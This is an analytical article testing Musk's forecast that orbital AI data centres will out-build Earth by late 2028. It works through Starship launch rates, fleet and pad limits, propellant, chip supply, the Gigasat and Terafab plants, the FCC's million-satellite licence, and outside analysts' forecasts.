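Starship's launch rate could grow faster than Falcon 9's did. Each Falcon 9 flight needs a new upper stage, so SpaceX can launch only as often as it can build upper stages. Many Falcon boosters also land at sea and take days to get back to port, while Starship's stages are meant to return to the pad. In Falcon 9's early years, a lack of customers held back launches, but SpaceX already has more satellites planned for Starship than the rocket can carry.

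Reusing the upper stage is also the hardest part of the plan. Falcon's boosters never reach orbital speed, so they avoid the intense heating that a Ship has to survive on its return. SpaceX has reflown one Falcon booster 34 times, according to the prospectus for its share sale, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But the company took 15 months to go from its first booster landing, in December 2015, to its first reflight. The same delay after November's catch would put a Ship's second flight in February 2028. SpaceX will probably be quicker this time, but reflying a Ship once would still be far short of reflying it every day.

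### How many rockets, and how soon each can fly again

The fleet SpaceX needs depends on its turnaround, the time from one launch of a stage to the next launch of the same stage:

**stages in the fleet = launches per day × turnaround in days**

The formula applies to Ships and boosters separately. The results below are rounded up and include no spares.

| Launches per month | Launches per day | Fleet with a one-day turnaround | Fleet with a six-day turnaround | Fleet with a 30-day turnaround |
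|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 | 4 | 20 | 99 |
| 200 | 6.6 | 7 | 40 | 198 |
| 400 | 13.1 | 14 | 79 | 395 |
| 725 | 23.8 | 24 | 143 | 715 |
| 1,190 | 39.1 | 40 | 235 | 1,173 |

SpaceX has the most to gain from faster turnaround. Cutting it from 30 days to one would let the same fleet fly 30 times as often, which is almost five of the seven doublings needed to reach 100 launches a month. Having five times as many rockets as well would complete the 150-fold increase. This is the best argument that Starship's growth need not resemble Falcon 9's.

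Without reuse, 100 launches a month would be unachievable. Each Starship has 39 engines, 33 on the booster and six on the Ship, so SpaceX would have to build 3,900 engines a month and use each only once. If each Ship could fly again after 30 days, SpaceX would need 99 Ships by the end of 2028, or about four new ones a month from now on. That looks possible for a company with a large rocket factory, but a fleet of 715 by that date looks impossible.

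Musk estimates that 20 to 30 Ships could make 10,000 launches a year, or 27.4 a day. Each Ship would have to launch every 17.5 hours in a fleet of 20, or every 26 hours in a fleet of 30. The Ship on Flight 15 flew for 22.5 hours. If every mission took that long, 20 Ships could not reach 10,000 launches a year. Thirty could, but ground crews would have less than four hours between flights to inspect each Ship, load several dozen satellites, stack it on a booster and fill its tanks.

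A Ship could return sooner, once the Earth's rotation brings the landing site back under its orbit. This happens roughly every 12 hours for the dawn–dusk orbit that AI1 needs. With 30 Ships, a 12-hour mission would leave each Ship 14 hours on the ground between flights. The Earth's rotation also limits launches into that orbit to around dawn or dusk, so a Ship that misses one launch time waits half a day for the next. In practice each Ship would fly once a day, and 10,000 launches a year would take 28 Ships.

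Musk's arithmetic is right if every Ship flies every day of the year and none needs time off for repairs. Nobody has come near this with a vehicle that returns from orbit. The Space Shuttle's record was 54 days between two launches of Atlantis in 1985. NASA designed the Shuttle in the 1970s and flew it with crews aboard, so the comparison is rather unfair. But after eight years of reflying boosters, the best turnaround for SpaceX's own Falcon 9 was still about nine days.

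Heat-shield tiles will probably determine how much faster a Ship can be reused. They protect it from the heat of re-entry, and if a crew has to check and replace them by hand, the Ship cannot fly again within hours. SpaceX now has an intact V3 Ship to examine, so it should soon know much more about the work involved. The booster, which returns within seven minutes of launch, is easier to reuse quickly and could in principle fly several times a day.

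### Launch pads and permits

A pad can handle only one rocket at a time. After each launch, crews have to check the pad for damage, refill its tanks and stack the next rocket. All of this year's Starship flights used the second pad at Starbase. SpaceX began rebuilding the first pad in October 2025 and has not launched from it since.

SpaceX is also preparing two sites in Florida, pad 39A at NASA's Kennedy Space Center and Complex 37 at the neighbouring Cape Canaveral base. The page description of Lausson's article mentions a booster lying on its side, ready to travel to Florida. The government's environmental reviews, completed in 2025 and early 2026, cap the number of launches from each site. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, must also license the flights.

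| Site | Starship pads built or planned | Launches a year covered by the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Starbase, Texas | 2 | 25 |
| Pad 39A, Florida | 1 | 44 |
| Complex 37, Florida | 2 | 76 |
| **Total** | **5** | **145** |

That allowance is 12 launches a month, about an eighth of the 100 needed to add 1 GW at Musk's figure of 10 MW per launch. If every launch carried AI1s, SpaceX could add 0.04 to 0.07 GW a month, or 0.12 GW at Musk's figure. Data centres on Earth already add about 2 GW a month.

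The limits don't restrict SpaceX today, and regulators can raise them. In May 2025 the FAA raised the Starbase limit from 5 to 25 launches a year, and in August 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up launch approvals. But people living near the launch sites have to put up with the noise of every launch and the sonic booms of every landing, and the reviews for the two Florida sites each took well over a year. A review that began now and took 20 months would end in August 2028. SpaceX would have to ask for more than 1,000 launches a year very soon, before it could show that Starship flies reliably.

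Even with unlimited permits, five pads might be too few. Falcon 9's busiest pad has hosted two launches about two days apart. If all five Starship pads sustained that pace, they would host 76 launches a month.

The dawn–dusk orbit further limits launches to short periods, because a rocket that leaves an hour early or late puts its satellites in an orbit with more time in shadow. If each pad could support one launch around dawn and one around dusk, five pads could handle ten launches a day, or about 304 a month. That would be enough for Musk's figures, which require 100 launches a month for 1 GW and 200 for 2 GW. Launching 725 to 1,190 AI1 missions a month would require 12 to 20 pads.

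A rocket bound for this orbit heads almost due south or north, and the direct southern route from Starbase, in Texas, runs along the coast of Mexico. Florida isn't an obvious choice for these launches either, but SpaceX has flown Falcon 9s south from there over Cuba. It may have to launch most AI satellites from Florida or build pads elsewhere.

### Propellant

A V3 Starship burns roughly 5,200 tonnes of propellant per flight, about 1,100 tonnes of it liquid methane and 4,100 tonnes liquid oxygen. A road tanker carries about 20 tonnes, so each flight takes some 260 truckloads. At 100 flights a month, a truck would arrive about every 100 seconds, day and night. SpaceX would need pipelines for the methane and its own plants to extract oxygen from the air. It has planned one such plant for Starbase.

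The United States produces enough natural gas to fuel Starship at these launch rates. Each month, 100 launches would use about 113,000 tonnes of methane, or 0.2% of American natural gas production, and 1,190 launches would use about 2%.

Supplying oxygen is the bigger job. For 100 launches a month, SpaceX would need more than 13,000 tonnes a day, the output of about three of the world's largest air-separation units. Making liquid oxygen takes roughly 0.6 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, so these plants would draw about a third of a gigawatt around the clock. At 1,190 launches a month they would draw about 4 GW, as much power as the new satellites would add for computing each month. SpaceX wants to go to orbit partly because electricity on the ground is scarce, and the plants would add to that scarcity, though their demand would grow only if the launch rate did.

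This requires large industrial plants at each launch site but no new technology. The plants take years to build, and SpaceX would have to order most of them before it knew how quickly Starship could fly.

### Weather and accidents

Storms, lightning and strong high-altitude winds stop launches, and Texas and Florida both get hurricanes. If weather closed the pads for one day in five, SpaceX would need to launch 25% more often on the remaining days to keep the same average. Having five pads would only partly help, because the three in Florida are close enough together for one storm to shut them all.

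Accidents could cause much longer delays. After Flight 12, SpaceX could not launch again until the FAA closed a mishap investigation, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceX Gears Up For Starship Flight Test July 16* (2026). Falcon 9, which has a far longer record, returned to service 15 days after a failure in July 2024.

A 99% success rate, though excellent for a rocket, would be too low at these launch rates. If each failure stopped flights for two weeks, a Starship fleet capable of 100 launches a month would have one failure for each month of flying and would average only about 68 launches a month. A fleet capable of 400 would fail about once every eight days of flying and average about 140. To launch Starship thousands of times a year, SpaceX needs either a far better success rate or a regulator that lets other Starships fly while it investigates a failure.

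Starship has not yet reached 99% reliability. All four flights this year released their satellites, but the upper stage lost an engine during ascent on two of them. Five of the 15 flights since 2023 failed, all with older versions of the rocket.

### Other uses for Starship

SpaceX cannot give every Starship launch to AI satellites. It wants 100,000 satellites in its Starlink V3 network, according to Wall, and Falcon 9 cannot carry them. The Space Review, citing the prospectus, says Starship can carry 60 V3s per flight, or 50 V2 Mobiles, which SpaceX is building to connect directly to phones. Launching 100,000 V3s would therefore take about 1,670 flights. Over five years, that would be 28 a month, more than the 19 a month that this year's trend suggests for the end of 2028.

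SpaceX has a good reason to put Starlink first. Its connectivity business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, while its AI business lost $6.4 billion. New Starlink satellites also bring in money from existing customers. SpaceX might still choose AI if it expected much higher revenue, but shareholders would have to accept slower growth in its most profitable business.

NASA is also waiting for Starship, which it has chosen to land astronauts on the Moon. A Ship uses most of its propellant to reach low Earth orbit and cannot go much farther until other Starships refill its tanks, according to *SpaceX's next Starship breathes fire for 1st time in prelaunch test* (2026). SpaceX plans to test this refuelling with two launches in early 2027. It then plans a docking test with NASA's Orion capsule in mid-2027, an uncrewed Moon landing in late 2027 and a crewed one in 2028.

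Estimates of the tanker flights needed for each landing range from six to 22. Counting a lander and an orbiting fuel depot for each, the two landings would take 16 to 48 launches, and the tests would bring the total to between 19 and 51. At December's planned pace of one launch every 33 days, SpaceX would make about 22 flights in the next two years. The Moon programme alone could need nearly all of those flights, or more than twice as many.

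Lunar flights matter now because SpaceX also needs early Starship flights to test AI1 and practise reuse, but they would hardly matter at 100 launches a month. Tanker flights do help with reuse, since they test the same rocket and landings.

### The target of 10,000 launches a year

Musk has said that SpaceX is aiming for 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030, according to Wall, which is more than one an hour. In its prospectus, SpaceX describes a rocket with "rapid turnaround times akin to commercial aviation" and expects tower catches to allow several launches a day, but it does not promise 10,000 a year.

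Some evidence favours SpaceX. It told investors in June that Starship would begin delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of 2026, and Starship did so in September. SpaceX also caught a Ship at the first attempt. It spent $3 billion on Starship research and development in 2025, and few companies could pay for a programme of this size while also building data centres.

SpaceX's earlier forecasts of Starship's launch rate were much too high. In November 2024, Kathy Lueders, then the general manager of Starbase, said that the company hoped to catch a Ship within about six months and to make as many as 25 launches in 2025. It made five launches that year, and the catch took two years. SpaceX was more cautious in its prospectus, writing that its target cadence would require "significant progress on several key milestones", in a passage quoted by The Space Review. It also listed failure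 or delay in reaching the required cadence among the risks to its business, as Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* noted.

Suppose, though, that SpaceX does reach 10,000 launches a year on time, and that its launch rate grows by the same percentage every month from now until then. If "by 2030" means the start of that year, the rate would double every 3.6 months and reach about 77 launches a month in December 2028. If it means the end of 2030, the rate in December 2028 would be only about 24 launches a month.

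| When Starship reaches 833 launches a month | Launches in December 2028 | New computing that month, with AI1 at 5.5 MW per launch | New computing that month, at Musk's 10 MW per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2030 | 77 | 0.42 GW | 0.77 GW |
| End of 2030 | 24 | 0.13 GW | 0.24 GW |

Neither row reaches 1 GW a month, even with every launch carrying AI satellites, as assumed in both. The launch rate could rise faster at first and slow down later, but a slow start is more likely because SpaceX still has work to do, including reflying a Ship and building pads and oxygen plants. To add the 4 GW a month that Musk's forecast for orbital computing requires by the end of 2028, SpaceX would have to launch at least five times as often as his own launch target implies, even at 10 MW per launch.

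## Factories, chips and licences

Even if Starship could fly hundreds of times a month, SpaceX would need satellites, chips to put in them and permission to operate them. It received most of the permission in November. Its satellite factory is unfinished, and the company's production target for late 2027 is only a twelfth of 1 GW a month. Chips are the hardest problem. While they are scarce, orbital computing can outpace data centres on Earth only if more than half of the world's new supply goes into orbit.

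### The Gigasat factory

SpaceX plans to build its AI satellites at Gigasat, in Bastrop, east of Austin, Texas. The site already makes the terminals that connect customers to Starlink. Grush and Arroyo (2026), in *Elon Musk shows detailed design of AI data center satellite*, reported that the expanded factory will have more than 11 million square feet of buildings, about one square kilometre, on over 1,000 acres. That is a million square feet more than Tesla's car factory nearby, according to The Real Deal's *Musk’s SpaceX eyes 11M sf “Gigasat” factory in Bastrop County* (2026).

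In August, Jin (2026) reported in *Тут собирают спутники Starlink* that SpaceX was working on a new phase of the expansion, which would take a year. That schedule leaves only a few months before "late 2027", the earliest date SpaceX gives for starting to produce and deploy thousands of AI satellites.

SpaceX's target for late 2027 is 1 GW of computing a year, according to Uko (2026), in *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory*. That is about 700 satellites, or 0.08 GW, a month. Musk also thought 100 GW might be possible by 2030. Assuming that is also a yearly rate and output grows by the same percentage every month, the two targets imply 0.83 GW a month in December 2028 if "by 2030" means the start of that year, and 0.39 GW if it means the end. On either reading, Musk's own factory targets would not reach 1 GW a month by the end of 2028.

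SpaceX launched about 2,500 Starlink satellites in 2025, or about 208 a month. Adding 1 GW a month would take 8,333 AI1 satellites a month, 40 times as many. An AI1 is also much heavier than a Starlink V2 Mini. The Starlink V3 is closer in mass, but SpaceX has launched only 72 of them. Starship's low flight rate has limited that number more than the factory's speed has.

Building 100,000 two-tonne machines a year would not be extraordinary in the car industry, where large plants make several times as many. Musk also argues, reasonably, that an AI satellite is easier to design than a Starlink because it needs no complex antennas. But unlike a car, each satellite must unfold 600 square metres of solar panel and pump coolant for five years without maintenance. At 1 GW a month, Gigasat would finish a satellite about every five minutes, day and night, and each month it would make solar arrays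 covering five times its own floor area.

### Solar arrays

Each gigawatt of computing needs 1.25 GW of solar arrays, so SpaceX would need 15, 30 or 60 GW of arrays a year at the three reference rates.

In January 2026, Musk said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that SpaceX and Tesla were each working towards making 100 GW of solar panels a year in the United States, and that this might take about three years. Either company's planned output would be enough for 4 GW of orbital computing a month. But three years would run to January 2029, and SpaceX would need the panels several months before the satellites started work. Tesla also wants to sell panels for use on the ground. SpaceX's description of Gigasat gives no figure for its solar output, although Grush and Arroyo reported that several of its buildings would make panels.

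A shortage of cells seems unlikely to stop SpaceX. Starlink satellites already use ordinary silicon cells, and even 60 GW a year would be only a tenth of the roughly 600 GW of solar panels the world installs annually. Most of the world's cells come from China, however, and American tariffs make them expensive to import. It is harder to turn cells into arrays that weigh less than 2 kg per square metre, fold into a thin slab and open reliably in orbit, and nobody makes such arrays by the square kilometre.

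### Why a chip shortage limits orbit too

An AI processor needs two parts that few companies can make. One is the logic chip that does the calculations, which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes for Nvidia and most of its rivals. The other is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Nishball and colleagues argue that there is too little HBM, and too little TSMC capacity on N3, one of its most advanced manufacturing processes, to make all the processors companies want. Companies can now find data centres with power more easily than chips to fill them.

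They call chip production a "universal" constraint because it applies wherever the chips are used. A satellite doesn't have to wait for a grid connection, but its operator still has to wait for chips from TSMC. Spending more can't shorten that wait quickly, because a new chip factory takes years to build.

Nishball and colleagues expect companies to fly smaller, more specialised chips, like the ones Tesla designs for self-driving cars, rather than Nvidia's largest processors. If those chips used ordinary memory, they would avoid the HBM shortage, but they would still need capacity on an advanced production line.

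The chip shortage also weakens the case for orbit, which is attractive when a company has chips but no electricity for them. If buildings with power lack chips, as SemiAnalysis believes, a company can start using a new processor soonest by installing it on the ground. Musk said in October that power and cooling were the tighter limits, and SpaceX may find that true of its own sites. But the forecast covers the whole world, and it would come true only if companies with half of the world's new chips preferred orbit.

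### More than half of the world's new chips

Suppose the world makes enough AI chips each month for T gigawatts of computing, and companies use them all. If O gigawatts go into orbit, T − O are left for Earth. Orbit overtakes Earth when:

**O > T − O, which means O > T ÷ 2**

Sending chips to orbit therefore lowers the monthly rate that orbit has to exceed. If T is 2 GW, orbit passes Earth at just over 1 GW a month, which would take half as many satellites and launches as a simple comparison with today's rate suggests.

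The table shows this calculation for three values of T. The first is about today's rate of construction on Earth, the second is close to the middle case for the end of 2028, and the third is slightly above the high case. The last two columns compare the total number of GB300 processors, at an assumed 72 per AI1, with the 200,000 a month that SpaceX planned to install on the ground.

| World supply of new AI chips (T) | Orbit must exceed | Processors sent to orbit per month | Compared with SpaceX's planned 200,000 |
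|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GW a month | 1 GW a month | 0.6 million | 3 times |
| 4 GW a month | 2 GW a month | 1.2 million | 6 times |
| 8 GW a month | 4 GW a month | 2.4 million | 12 times |

SpaceX's 200,000 processors a month are about a fifth of the current world supply. If SpaceX stopped building on the ground and launched them all, it would fill nearly 2,800 satellites and add 0.33 GW in orbit each month.

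The share of chips would have to be about 54%, slightly more than half, because an AI1 runs its rack at only about 86% of full power, so the same processor counts for less in orbit than on the ground. For orbit to add twice as much as Earth in 2029, a modest reading of "greatly exceed", it would need at least two-thirds of the supply.

SpaceX cannot buy that much unless it outbids Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, which have data centres under construction and contracts for the chips to go in them. Those companies could instead send their own chips into orbit. SpaceX says AI1 will accept computing modules from any provider, so it could charge them to carry the chips. But Google, the only one of the four with chips already in orbit, plans just two more satellites in 2027.

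The half-of-supply rule has one exception, which is a severe shortage of electricity on Earth. If Earth could not power half of the chips, orbit would only have to exceed what Earth could power. For example, if factories made chips for 6 GW a month and the ground had power for only 2 GW, orbit would need just over 2 GW, or about a third of the chips. About 2 GW of chips would still be idle, and their owners could launch those too.

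This is close to the situation Musk predicts, but it requires power on the ground to fall below half the chip supply by the end of 2028. If the chip supply is 4 GW by then, construction on Earth would have to fall below its present pace, despite the 60 GW of data centres that SemiAnalysis counts as under construction. A power shortage that severe looks more plausible in the 2030s.

### From chip delivery to working satellite

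A processor bound for orbit also takes longer to put into use. SpaceX has to mount it, build it into a satellite and test the satellite, which might take two months. Moving the satellite to the launch site and waiting for a rocket could take another month. Climbing to the final orbit and passing checks might take two more. These are guesses, but a total of about five months seems reasonable for a mature production line. On the ground, a rack that arrives at a finished building can be running in about a month.

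Satellites that start work in December 2028 would therefore contain chips delivered around July. If the world's chip supply is growing by 40% a year, it will be about 13% smaller in July than in December.

The delay matters much more during a fast build-up. Suppose SpaceX doubles its orbital deployment every three months and brings 2 GW into use in December 2028. The chips for that 2 GW would have arrived in July. To keep doubling, SpaceX would need to receive chips for 6.3 GW in December, more than the world would be making in the middle case. It would therefore reach the chip limit before the satellites were working.

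Waiting also costs money. The computing hardware alone costs about $1 million for 30.5 kW, or $33 billion per gigawatt, on Nishball and colleagues' figures. At 1 GW a month, four extra months of waiting would leave about $130 billion of hardware idle at any time, about two-thirds of what analysts expect SpaceX to invest in 2028. SpaceX could shorten the delay by building satellites in advance and adding the computing modules last, but it would still have to launch the satellites and raise their orbits.

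### What Terafab could add by late 2028

Musk's answer to the chip shortage is Terafab, a joint venture of SpaceX and Tesla that plans to make logic chips, memory and finished packages in one Texas complex. It eventually aims to produce a terawatt of computing a year, or 83 GW a month. In August, *Gov. Greg Abbott announces $16.8 billion SpaceX chip manufacturing plant in Texas* (Kite, 2026) reported that the plant would be in Grimes County, north-west of Houston.

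On the October earnings call, Musk said volume chip production was "at least in the set of possible outcomes" for the third or fourth quarter of 2028. He put "big error bars" on the date and called the schedule insanely fast, according to Cherney (2026) in *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*. The first milestone is a working test chip from a research facility in Austin, planned for May or June 2027. The chip will be a simple memory circuit of the kind manufacturers use to refine a new process.

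Two years from announcement to volume production would be remarkably fast. TSMC, the most experienced chipmaker, broke ground on its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. Terafab would have to move faster without having run a chip factory before. Intel joined the project in April and could help a great deal, but neither side has explained what Intel will do.

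The most advanced chips also require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. When an analyst asked Musk whether SpaceX had ordered any, he did not answer directly but thanked ASML for speeding up deliveries, which hints at orders but does not confirm them.

Even if Terafab reaches volume production in September as planned, it could contribute very little by the end of 2028. An advanced wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips, usually takes three or four months to produce, and packaging takes several more weeks. If volume production means starting to process large numbers of wafers, the first chips will be ready around the new year. Even if it means finished chips, they will not be working in orbit until about February 2029.

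A new factory would also produce few chips at first. If two-thirds of the chips work, a wafer yields perhaps 20 processors the size of a GB300, so 1 GW of computing takes about 26,000 wafers. A factory that processed 5,000 wafers a month in its first few months would supply chips for about 0.2 GW a month, and a new manufacturer would probably get fewer working chips from each wafer.

TSMC originally planned to spend $12 billion on an Arizona plant making 20,000 wafers a month. At that price, $16.8 billion would buy capacity for about 28,000 wafers a month, or roughly 1 GW of chips a month at full output. It would probably buy less, because newer processes need more equipment and Terafab is also meant to make memory.

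The largest plans for chip production are for well after 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* reports that Terafab has informally told equipment makers about this target, with about 70% of the wafers going to memory. In SemiAnalysis's most favourable scenario for orbital computing, Terafab adds about a million wafers a month by 2040. The chips for Musk's 2028 forecast therefore have to come from existing factories, which also supply other customers.

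### The licence for a million satellites

Satellite operators in the United States need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to use radio frequencies, and the FCC also reviews their plans for disposing of dead satellites. SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026, and the FCC accepted the application for review five days later. On 25 November, the FCC authorised up to a million satellites in a 14-page order with conditions, according to *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026).

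In the technical attachment to its application, SpaceX requested altitudes from 500 to 2,000 km. But the FCC authorised only 500 to 1,002 km, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. That limit rules out, for now, the dawn–dusk orbits above 1,400 km that never pass through the Earth's shadow.

SpaceX can use only part of the authorised altitude range for now. According to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026), the order covers six altitude bands. Two lie below 600 km, where air drag brings a dead satellite down fairly soon, and the FCC accepted SpaceX's disposal plan for those. The other four start at 686 km or higher, and SpaceX must file a final debris plan before using them. The FCC normally requires satellites to re-enter within five years of finishing their mission. SpaceX wants the option of moving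 some to other orbits around the Earth or the Sun instead, and the FCC postponed a decision on that.

The FCC's deadlines are generous. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that SpaceX must have one satellite in place by November 2033, 10% of the million by 2035, half by 2038 and all of them by 2040. At 1 GW a month, SpaceX would launch the first 100,000 in a year. At 4 GW a month, it would launch the whole million in two and a half years. The deadlines are a poor guide to SpaceX's real schedule, because they exist to stop companies from holding frequencies they don't use.

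The licence also allows more than enough satellites for the forecast. If SpaceX doubled its deployment every three months and reached 1 GW a month in December 2028, it would have about 40,000 AI satellites in orbit by then. At 4 GW a month, it would have about 160,000. For comparison, SpaceX plans to deploy 42,000 Starlinks.

### Collisions, re-entry and astronomy

All these satellites would crowd into a narrow part of space. Nishball and colleagues point out that dawn–dusk orbits are a single slot within the sun-synchronous orbits, which are only a small part of low Earth orbit. Most satellites in sun-synchronous orbits fly between 600 and 800 km, so SpaceX's two approved bands avoid the worst of the traffic, though not all of it. Boucher notes that the first satellites would fly just below Canadian ones.

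In theory, the satellites would fit. An orbit at 550 km is about 43,500 km long. If SpaceX filled a band 50 km thick with layers one kilometre apart, 40,000 satellites would be about 54 km from their neighbours in the same layer, and 160,000 would be about 14 km apart. Using both bands would double the spacing. Satellites following the same path in the same direction also drift past each other slowly, so a collision between two of them would be far less violent than one with a satellite crossing their path.

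This depends on the satellites staying under control. If one in 100 failed, a fleet of 40,000 would include 400 dead satellites, each 70 m wide, sinking through the layers below. SpaceX has much more experience of avoiding collisions than anyone else, but that experience is with smaller satellites spread over many different orbits. The company might have to slow its launches if the first few thousand AI1s proved unreliable.

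The Secure World Foundation, a non-profit that works on the safe use of space, told the FCC that the new applications were "a qualitative shift" in scale. It asked for a review of launch pollution and the atmospheric effects of so many re-entering satellites. Adding 1 GW a month would eventually mean burning up more than 200,000 tonnes of old satellites a year. But few of the satellites launched by 2028 would come down before 2032, so re-entry does little to limit the number that could be launched to meet Musk's forecast.

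Astronomers object that the satellites will spoil telescope images. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the approval. It warns that large satellites in high orbits could stay bright for longer at night, and that their waste heat could interfere with infrared telescopes. The concern about heat is reasonable, because each satellite has 110 square metres of radiator at nearly 60°C. The FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction.

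Opponents can ask the FCC to reconsider or take it to court, but such cases are slow, and SpaceX can usually keep launching in the meantime. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, called the approval historic, so he is unlikely to reverse it. The limits on how often Starship may take off are a much bigger regulatory obstacle for 2028. A serious collision could change that, because it would give the FCC a reason to restrict the fleet under its debris rules.

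## What outside analysts expect, and the dispute over cost

No outside forecast shows orbit adding more computing than Earth by the end of 2028. One scenario comes fairly close, and the others show much smaller amounts or a start in the 2030s. Cost is a large part of the reason. A Google executive said this autumn that data centres in space could cost up to 100 times as much as those on the ground. Detailed estimates put the cost at three to four times as much today, and it could fall to about twice as much by 2028.

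### Forecasts of orbital capacity

In May 2026 Forethought published two scenarios as rough lower and upper limits. In the slow one, Starship becomes rapidly reusable only in mid-2030. In 2031, three years after Musk's date, SpaceX has 18 Starships, each flying every six days. Their 1,095 launches carry about 4 GW into orbit that year, or 0.33 GW a month.

In the fast scenario, Starship starts delivering Starlink V3 satellites in 2026, as it has since done, and becomes rapidly reusable in 2027. SpaceX opens two more factories by the end of 2027 and has at least 48 Starships by early 2028. Each can fly once a day, and together they make more than 10,000 launches that year. By the end of 2030, up to 100 GW is operating in orbit. That averages 2.8 GW a month over three years, which would be faster than today's rate of building on Earth but slower than the 4 GW a month likely by late 2028.

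The fast scenario therefore depends on reuse, factories and permits all going well, and still falls somewhat short. Its case for rapid factory growth is also weak. Forethought writes that Falcon 9 production rose from about 25 rockets in 2020 to 165 in 2025, but those are launch counts. SpaceX reused most of the boosters, so it built far fewer complete rockets. Forethought thinks orbit is unlikely to hold a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030, though it could take much of the new capacity later in that decade.

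Nishball and colleagues at SemiAnalysis mainly forecast costs. In their base case, orbital computing costs more than four times as much as ground computing in 2026, about 30% more by the early 2030s and the same by about 2040. The first large orbital data centres could appear around 2030. Until then they see little need for orbital computing, because data-centre capacity outside China could grow from 89 GW in 2026 to as much as 338 GW in 2030, an average of up to 5.2 GW a month. In their "Elon Musk" case, where building on Earth becomes much harder, the costs are nearly equal by the early 2030s and orbit could eventually add several hundred gigawatts a year.

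Morgan Stanley expects SpaceX to have about 8 GW of AI data centres in 2028 and 16 GW in 2030, with very little of it in space, according to Wang's *Morgan Stanley Agrees SpaceX Can Deploy 8 Gigawatts of AI Data Center*. Wang is a blogger, but he probably read the bank's report, because his revenue figures of $319 billion in 2030 and $3.3 trillion in 2040 match those in Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX’s $3.3 Trillion Revenue Forecast Depends on Creating New Markets* (2026). That growth in capacity from 2028 to 2030 averages 0.33 GW a month, so the orbital part must be well below that. The bank expects 380 GW in 2040, which means adding an average of 3 GW a month through the 2030s. Even that rate, which covers ground and orbit together, is less than Earth will probably add each month in late 2028.

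The bank may also expect computing in orbit to become slightly cheaper than on the ground in 2031, at $6.50 per watt a year against $6.80. This forecast comes from an anonymous summary, 0dev's *SpaceX Orbital AI Computing to Undercut Nvidia Ground Solutions by 2031*, so it deserves little weight. It would fit the bank's other numbers, since SpaceX would have little reason to move most of its computing into orbit before then. But Nishball and colleagues' monthly costs come to nearly $40 per watt a year in orbit today, so costs would have to fall sixfold in five years, which would be very fast.

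The investment research firm Morningstar expects the main technical questions to stay open until at least 2028. In its most optimistic scenario, "Moonshot", orbital data centres hold 20% of AI computing capacity by 2040. If orbit outpaced Earth every month from 2029, it would hold more than half by 2040, because most of today's chips would have been retired. Morningstar's optimistic scenarios assume multiple Starship launches a week, while Musk's forecast requires many launches a day. Even seven launches a week would carry only about 0.17 GW of AI1 satellites a month.

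If SpaceX launched all of Jeff Pu's 10,000 racks, or 2.8 GW, within a single year, it would add 0.23 GW a month.

In the filing for its share sale, SpaceX sets a far higher long-term goal of 100 GW a year, according to New Space Economy (2026). Dolphin Research, a broker's research service, expects launches on that scale after 2030.

| Forecast | Period | New orbital compute per month | What explains the gap with Musk |
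|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | End of 2028 | More than Earth adds, probably about 4 GW | |
| Forethought, fast | 2028–2030 average | 2.8 GW | Fewer or less productive launches |
| Forethought, slow | 2031 | 0.33 GW | Rapid reuse arrives in mid-2030 |
| Morgan Stanley, in Wang | 2029–2030 average | Well under 0.33 GW | SpaceX builds mostly on the ground |
| Pu | One year, assumed | 0.23 GW | Too few racks |
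| Morningstar, Moonshot | Once Starship is rapidly reusable | Under 0.2 GW | Launches per week, not per hour |
| Nishball and colleagues, base case | 2028 | Close to zero | High cost and enough room on Earth |
| SpaceX's long-term goal | After 2030 | 8.3 GW | A later date |

### The optimists, and who has money at stake

Shaun Maguire's model, which prompted Musk's forecast, depends very little on orbital computing. An average of 17 GW of computing on the ground, at $40 billion per GW, would earn $680 billion of the $731 billion it projects for 2028. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs both expected about $160 billion for that year, according to Basenor's *Morgan Stanley Projects SpaceX at $3.4T Revenue by 2040* (2026). Musk replied to Maguire that people may be seriously underestimating SpaceX's capital efficiency, 界面 reported. Even if SpaceX can build more on the ground with its money than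 people expect, the same may not be true in orbit.

Maguire has said he plans to keep Sequoia's SpaceX shares forever (Ehsan, 2026, *Sequoia’s Sean Maguire Compares SpaceX to ‘Nvidia Three Years Ago’*). Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs led SpaceX's public share sale, which gave them a reason to make generous forecasts, so Morgan Stanley's low figure for orbit is more convincing.

SpaceX's finance chief told investors in October that new computing capacity pays for itself in under a year at current rents, according to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*. SemiAnalysis reached the same conclusion, estimating that SpaceX can charge $30–50 billion a year per gigawatt because it delivers faster than anyone else. Both claims are about data centres on the ground, so they are weak evidence about orbital computing, which costs more to build.

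Starcloud sells orbital computing, so it has an interest in its success. It wants to attach modules of roughly 40 MW to a central spine with a large shared solar array, instead of flying thousands of separate satellites. Forethought found the company's published cost estimates too optimistic, but said Starcloud might have engineering ideas that Forethought had missed. Planet, which built the Suncatcher prototype with Google, also stands to gain. In an email quoted by Michigan Public (2026), its chief executive, Will Marshall, called orbital data centres "an idea whose time has come" but said the date when they become cheaper was debatable.

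The sceptics have interests too. OpenAI's Sam Altman, who called the idea "ridiculous" under current conditions, competes with Musk's AI business. SemiAnalysis sells a cost model of space data centres, which should be worth more to customers who take the idea seriously.

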